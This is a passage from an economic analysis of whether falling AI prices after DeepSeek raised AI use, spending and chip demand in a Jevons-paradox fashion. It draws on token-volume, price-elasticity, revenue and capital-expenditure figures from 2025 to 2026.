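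The meaning became looser as the term spread. Rogelberg explained it to Fortune's readers as a theory that more efficient production increases demand for the product. This definition omits Jevons's paradoxical claim that using coal more efficiently increases coal consumption. Madhavi Venkatesan, one of two economists whom Northeastern University (2025) asked about the analogy, similarly said that Jevons was concerned with using up a limited resource, while people discussing AI looked only at the demand for AI. Her colleague Richeng Piao accepted the analogy and predicted higher GPU sales, energy use and market power for Nvidia.

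Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox*, an economist's column from April 2025, interprets Nadella's post more modestly, as only a warning to analysts not to assume that efficiency would reduce demand for GPUs, since demand could rise or fall. The column is right that theory alone doesn't settle the direction. It also argues that if GPU use did fall, it would plausibly fall only a little, but that doesn't follow if demand responds weakly to price. Even a small decline would have disappointed Nvidia's shareholders, who had paid for rapid growth.

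### Are rebounds usually that large?

Planet Money reported that most economists who measure rebounds in modern energy use find fairly small ones. Someone who buys a more efficient car may take a few more trips, but still burns less fuel over the car's lifetime. Some writers suspect that such studies miss wider effects. The journalist David Owen argued in 2010 that efficient refrigeration had led to second fridges in American homes and small ones in hotel rooms, and had helped air conditioning spread. Tim Harford, another journalist, replied that energy use per person in Britain had fallen by a third in his lifetime.

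The best defense of Nadella's argument is that drivers and householders already have most of the travel and cooling they want, while Britain in the 1860s was still finding new uses for steam. The newsletter suggested that Jevons's economy may have differed from today's in this way. AI in 2025 looked more like steam than like driving or home cooling. Yet researchers have also found Jevons paradoxes in mature activities such as irrigation, where more efficient watering can increase total water use, so a market's age is only a rough guide to whether the paradox will occur.

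Computing is a closer comparison than cars. APNIC's *The Jevons Paradox and Internet centrality* (2025) notes that an iPhone 16 has more than 100 times the performance and about three times the battery capacity of the first iPhone. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025), however, cites estimates that the world's data centres did 550 percent more computation in 2018 than in 2010 with only about 6 percent more electricity.

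These numbers can support either side. If computation had stayed at its 2010 level, the same gains in efficiency would have cut electricity use by about 84 percent. Electricity use instead rose by 6 percent, a rebound of about 107 percent, which is just above the 100 percent needed for a Jevons paradox. But that calculation assumes that efficiency caused all of the growth in computation. Smartphones and faster internet connections would have caused much of it anyway, so the true rebound was probably below 100 percent.

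### Do companies have enough for AI to do?

Cheaper tokens will not help a company that has no use for more of them. The Kent Clark Center called it "at best, questionable" that demand for AI would grow enough to make up for lower prices, but gave no estimate. Agriculture is a cautionary example, since it employed about 40 percent of American workers around 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today. Planet Money reported Brynjolfsson's explanation that farmers became vastly more productive, but people could only eat so much more.

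Whether lower prices lead to much more use of AI, as with air travel, or only a little more, as with food, depends partly on why companies weren't already using more of it. A price cut would make some projects worthwhile that had been too expensive, but it wouldn't help companies that couldn't trust the answers.

Reasoning models weaken that distinction, because a company can pay for more tokens to get a more reliable answer. A lower price then makes AI better as well as cheaper, which is close to what Bank of America's analysts expected. However, Amodei said this kind of training helped most on objectively measurable tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming. Much office work is harder to check, and in early 2025 nobody knew how much it would benefit.

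### Would Microsoft and Nvidia profit?

Even if customers spent far more on AI, the money might not go to Microsoft or Nvidia. The Kent Clark Center argued that investors had valued the big technology companies as if they would earn monopoly-like profits, and that DeepSeek pointed to a much more competitive market. Nvidia's largest customers were also developing their own chips. Meta's finance chief said on its earnings call the company hoped to use its own chips for some AI training from 2026.

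Microsoft could reply that it rents out computing whichever model customers choose. It added R1 to its own catalogue on the day of its earnings call, and Amazon offered R1 to its customers too. Quartz reported that the pressure was worse for AI start-ups, which often rent their computing from the same large companies they hope to displace. But Microsoft told investors that building AI capacity had helped lower its own cloud business's gross margin by two percentage points, to 70 percent.

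Microsoft's shares were down 4.2 percent on the morning after that call. Bakst (2025), in *Microsoft’s AI grew 157% year over year*, linked the fall to investors' worries about AI spending after DeepSeek. Results at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, could also explain the fall. Azure's revenue grew 31 percent, and the company forecast growth of no more than 32 percent for the following quarter. Azure's AI services grew faster than expected, but its ordinary cloud services fell short, which Microsoft blamed on problems with its sales approach.

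The second explanation fits the timing better. Investors had known about DeepSeek since at least Monday, when Microsoft's shares fell only 2.1 percent, but the Azure figures were new. Both may have contributed, since slower growth makes heavy spending harder to justify.

### Electricity and emissions

Environmental critics mostly accepted Nadella's prediction and objected to its consequences. Rogelberg cited the economic historian Albert Schram, who had argued in 2023 that more efficient AI would consume more natural resources, possibly until its growth became economically unsustainable. The Conversation's *DeepSeek claims to have cured AI's environmental headache* (2025) quoted a forecast that AI would use 85 to 134 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2027, about as much as the Netherlands. This objection is hard to reconcile with the one about small rebounds, because if most of an efficiency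 gain remains as a saving, better software reduces the electricity AI needs.

Wiesner and colleagues gave a reason to expect large rebounds from reasoning models in particular. Earlier booms in computing, such as video streaming, levelled off because people have limited time and attention. A reasoning model can search through more possible solutions or recheck its work without anybody watching, so Wiesner and colleagues see no natural limit to demand. They expect that even if hardware became ten times more efficient and software a thousand times, companies would probably use the gains for deeper reasoning and larger deployments.

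The best reply is that buyers have budgets, and extra reasoning usually improves an answer by less and less until the improvement isn't worth the electricity. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of compute, as in Amodei's example, a buyer spends the same amount however efficient the models become. At constant chip and power prices, electricity use then stays level too. That supports the researchers' claim that efficiency alone won't reduce AI's energy use. For energy use to grow, people would also have to find more tasks for AI, or more valuable ones.

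Wiesner and colleagues proposed limiting the total energy available to data centres, or taxing their environmental costs. A cap would limit energy use whatever the elasticity of demand. A tax would make computing more expensive, offsetting some of the price fall that Nadella was counting on.

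## Did cheaper AI raise use, spending and demand for chips?

Between January 2025 and late 2026, people used far more AI, spent more on it and bought many more chips to run it. Token use grew fastest, and customers' bills grew much more slowly. Lower prices were only one possible cause of the growth, because the models also became much better.

### The same ability for less, the best for more

The price of a given level of AI ability kept falling. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that this price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, on 31 January 2025, four days after the crash, OpenAI released a reasoning model that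 could score 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

The rate depends a lot on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a paper by MIT researchers, cites earlier estimates of a 24.5-fold annual fall on one set of mathematics problems and only a 3.23-fold fall on another. Roodman and Bye also found that prices fall fastest when a level of ability is new. They suggest that the first company to reach it can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, some of the early fall comes from thinner profit margins rather than efficiency. A reader, Nils Lehr, objected under their article that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss, so prices may have fallen faster than costs.

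The best models were getting more expensive. According to *There's not enough AI* (Tunguz, 2026), Anthropic launched Fable 5 in July 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of its Opus 5. That is close to the $60 that OpenAI charged for o1-preview before DeepSeek undercut it. The price of Google's leading Gemini model rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Opus 5.5, set to maximum effort, used almost three times as many tokens as the median model on one set of tests, at about $10 a task. At low effort, it used about a tenth as many.

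By the end of 2026, people could therefore get January 2025's level of AI for almost nothing, though those who always wanted the best model might have paid more for each task.

### How many tokens?

Google has published the clearest figures on AI use over time. It processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in the spring of 2024, 480 trillion a year later and more than 3.2 quadrillion by May 2026, according to Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026). Monthly use rose 49-fold in the first year and nearly sevenfold in the second. Use did "skyrocket", though it was already growing faster before Nadella's post than after it.

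Those totals cover all of Google's products, many of which are free. Users of free products don't pay per token, so Google's engineers decide how many tokens each request uses. Outside developers' use of Google's API, which lets their software call its models, is a better measure of paying demand. Google (2025) reported that developers used 7 billion tokens a minute through the API in the third quarter of 2025. That rose to 10 billion and then, by early 2026, to more than 16 billion, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026 it was nearly 32 billion, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

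API use rose about 4.6-fold in a year. At 16 billion tokens a minute, developers would use about 0.7 quadrillion a month, a little over a fifth of Google's total for May 2026. Google therefore probably didn't charge by the token for most of the tokens in the chart.

### What customers paid

Companies' spending on AI rose too, but more slowly than their use. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026) compared the two in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, using data from Ramp, a payments firm that issues corporate cards. He found that customers used 11.1 times as many tokens and spent 4.7 times as much. He does not date the comparison, but it probably covers about a year, since he also gives much larger increases for the whole period from January 2025.

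Tunguz says the price fell by 43 percent, but this doesn't fit his other numbers. If customers paid 4.7 times as much for 11.1 times as many tokens, the average token cost 4.7/11.1, or 0.42, of what it had before. That is a fall of 58 percent. With the constant-elasticity formula, and assuming that only the price changed,

e = ln(11.1) / ln(1/0.42) ≈ 2.8

Tunguz gives 4.3, which is the formula's result for a 43 percent fall. We can do the same calculation for OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) gives OpenRouter's figures for paid use between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026, and a more recent four-week comparison.

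| Data | Tokens | Spending | Average price | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, Tunguz's main comparison | × 11.1 | × 4.7 | × 0.42 | 2.8 |
| Ramp, January 2025 to November 2026 | × 84.8 | × 28.8 | × 0.34 | 4.1 |
| OpenRouter, January to November 2026 | × 44 | × 7.6 | × 0.17 | 2.2 |
| OpenRouter, latest four-week comparison | × 1.39 | × 1.00 | × 0.72 | 1.0 |

Taken at face value, the elasticities in the first three rows are well above the threshold of 1, and customers spent far more as tokens got cheaper. In the last row, token use rose 39 percent and spending did not grow. OpenRouter's measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.2 in the fourth. Flat spending with rising use means an elasticity of 1, so Kedrosky's *Chart of the Day* (2026) is mistaken in describing elasticity as falling "ever closer to zero".

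Both sources cover only part of the market. Tunguz notes that corporate card data omit direct contracts and purchases through cloud companies, which account for nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, who can switch models easily. Using a separate tracker, Tunguz reports that OpenRouter customers' spending rose 21-fold while their token use rose 50-fold, which implies a much smaller fall in price than EconoTimes' figures do.

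### Why 2.8 does not measure the response to price

The calculation attributes the whole increase in use to the lower price, although better models, agents and new users also contributed, and Ramp's totals can't separate their effects from that of price. If the true elasticity were 1, the fall in price on Ramp would have multiplied tokens by only 2.4, and other causes would have multiplied them by a further 4.7. If it were 0.5, the fall in price would have multiplied tokens by about 1.5, and other causes would have multiplied them by more than seven.

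The average price is also misleading because it can fall when nobody has cut a price. Agents reread the same instructions and documents at every step, and AI companies charge up to 90 percent less for text that they have recently processed and stored. Suppose a company buys a million tokens at $10 per million, then builds an agent that rereads another nine million tokens of stored text at $1 per million. The company now uses ten times as many tokens and spends 1.9 times as much, so its average price has fallen by 81 percent. The formula gives an elasticity of about 1.4, which would suggest a Jevons paradox, even though neither price changed.

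Switching to cheaper models has a similar effect. Chinese open models, which anyone can download, like R1, grew from a small share of OpenRouter's use in March 2026 to more than half by the summer, according to *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026). Token volume nearly tripled, while OpenRouter earned about 60 percent less per token. Some customers might have come only because the models were cheap, but others would otherwise have bought fewer, more expensive tokens.

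*Jevons or Bust*, from the large venture capital firm a16z, concludes that low prices appear to drive demand for tokens but "it’s a little hard to tell". The firm is uncertain even though, as an investor, it has good reason to want a Jevons paradox.

A sudden discount should give cleaner evidence, because the models and their uses change little in a few weeks. OpenRouter ran one in the summer of 2026 on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. OpenRouter announced that use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and use of Terra 5.6-fold, while use of Sol, which had no discount, rose 1.1-fold. It called this the Jevons paradox.

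However, about three quarters of Terra and Luna's gain in share came at the expense of companies other than OpenAI, according to OpenRouter's post *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. The two models' share of all tokens on the marketplace rose about elevenfold, from 0.7 to 7.8 percent. Since neither model's use rose more than 13.8-fold, total use on OpenRouter cannot have grown by much more than a third, if both comparisons cover the same days. The experiment shows that developers respond strongly when one seller cuts its price, but Nadella's argument concerns AI as a whole getting cheaper, in which case the extra demand cannot come from competitors' customers.

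### Do falling prices cancel rising volume?

Dubach argues that falling prices nearly cancel out the growth in use. He compares the 4.6-fold annual growth in Google's API use with estimates that the price of a given ability falls between 5-fold and 13-fold a year. If volume grows about as fast as price falls, revenue stays flat. He also cites an estimate, based on OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure data, that the short-run price elasticity of demand is "just above one".

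His explanation is that companies work to budgets. Suppose a bank has approved $2 million for AI to review contracts, and the price of tokens falls tenfold. The bank can now review ten times as many contracts for the same money, but its head of operations will struggle to persuade the finance department that a cheaper product deserves a bigger budget. So the bank still spends $2 million, and the seller can truthfully report a tenfold rise in use with no rise in revenue from the bank.

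Uber's experience partly fits this. Fortune (2026) reports that the company used up its entire AI budget in the first four months of 2026, largely on Anthropic's programming agent, and then capped monthly spending at $1,500 per employee. When employees spend up to the cap, cheaper tokens give them more AI without increasing Uber's bill. But the budget ran out because employees had found far more uses for AI than managers had planned for, and managers who value those uses can raise the cap next year.

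Dubach acknowledges that cheap tokens also encourage developers to build agents that use more tokens, the effect Zhang and Zhang modeled. Rebuilding software takes time, so a short-run estimate would mostly miss this effect.

A bigger problem with his comparison, which he also partly concedes, is that customers don't keep buying models of the same ability. If the price of every token on Google's API had fallen 13-fold while use grew 4.6-fold, Google's revenue from it would have dropped by almost two thirds. On Ramp, the average price fell by a factor of only 2.4. Customers seem to have used much of the improvement to get better answers instead of lower bills. Dubach gives evidence of this himself. In large companies, open models handle 19 percent of tokens but account for 4 percent of spending, which implies that companies pay between five and six times as much per token for other models.

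AI companies' revenue is also evidence against the view that falling prices cancel out rising volume, at least until the autumn of 2026. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, 13.6 times as much as a year earlier, according to Tunguz's analysis of its prospectus. He puts its net revenue retention at 900 percent, meaning that existing customers were spending nine times as much as before, so new customers cannot explain most of the growth. Tunguz attributes some of it to Opus 4.5, a model that lowered the cost of a task in November 2025. Anthropic's quarterly sales growth then rose from 48 to 132 percent. But Opus 4.5 was also better than its predecessor, so this doesn't isolate the effect of price either.

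Google Cloud, which sells AI along with ordinary computing, grew faster as tokens got cheaper. Its revenue rose 63 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 82 percent in the second, which Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, attributed to strong demand for AI. In the third quarter, revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion, according to Kanchwala in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*.

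The newest evidence is weaker. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly what it was two months earlier. Customers' spending on OpenRouter levelled off during the same autumn. Google's and Anthropic's figures end in September and June respectively, so they cannot show whether those companies slowed too. Two months is a short time in a market where a new model can restart growth or move it to a competitor.

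### Chips

Demand for chips rose sharply, contrary to investors' fears when they sold Nvidia. In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, according to the news agency Xinhua. By Dubach's count, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle spent $230 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, almost four times as much as two years earlier. They spent $560 billion over the first three quarters.

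Microsoft had not expected to increase its spending so fast. On the earnings call of 29 January 2025, two days after the crash, its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that capital expenditure would grow more slowly in fiscal 2026 (July 2025 to June 2026) than in fiscal 2025. Nadella was telling investors at the time that efficiency would bring "exponentially more demand". Demand then exceeded Hood's plan. On the October 2025 call, she said that spending would instead grow faster in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2025. In the last quarter of 2025, Microsoft spent $37.5 billion, 66 percent more than the $22.6 billion it had spent a year earlier.

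Sales and capital expenditure could both rise simply because chips became more expensive. GPU rents help to show whether buyers wanted more computing. If more efficient models had left chips idle, rents should have fallen. According to Tunguz, they rose 48 percent in a year at the smaller cloud companies that specialise in GPUs, and one of them, CoreWeave, charged 30 to 50 percent more when customers renewed their leases. This is probably the best evidence that demand for computing grew faster than supply, because it reflects what customers would pay for existing chips. A shortage of new chips would also raise rents, but only if customers still wanted the old ones.

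It is less clear that cheaper AI caused this. Much of the demand came from AI companies developing better models. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 was almost $10 billion, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). An AI company might buy that much because efficient methods made each dollar of training more useful, as Amodei argued, or because competitors were buying more and it didn't want to fall behind. In the second case, it would have bought the chips whether or not AI became more efficient.

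### Buying ahead of revenue

Chip sales prove only that buyers expected demand. Microsoft said in January 2025 that more than half of its spending on cloud and AI was going into assets that would earn money for 15 years or more. Those were mostly data centres, and the company's return on them depends on how much computing people want around 2040. Alphabet had $1.08 trillion of commitments extending past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Customers were spending far less. Five companies' capital expenditure in one quarter of 2026 was more than four times OpenAI's annualised revenue, although some of that expenditure was not for AI.

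Hyperscalers answer that they are building to fill orders. Hood told investors in January 2025 that Microsoft had close to $300 billion of signed contracts still to deliver, and Google Cloud's backlog exceeded $460 billion by early 2026. Signed contracts are better evidence of demand than a forecast, but they depend on customers' ability to pay. Microsoft's contract bookings in that January report had jumped 67 percent, well above its expectations, because OpenAI had committed to buying more computing from Azure. OpenAI can keep such commitments only if its customers spend more or its investors keep covering the difference. If its revenue stayed flat for years instead of two months, some of the demand that Nvidia and Microsoft recorded in 2025 and 2026 would prove temporary.
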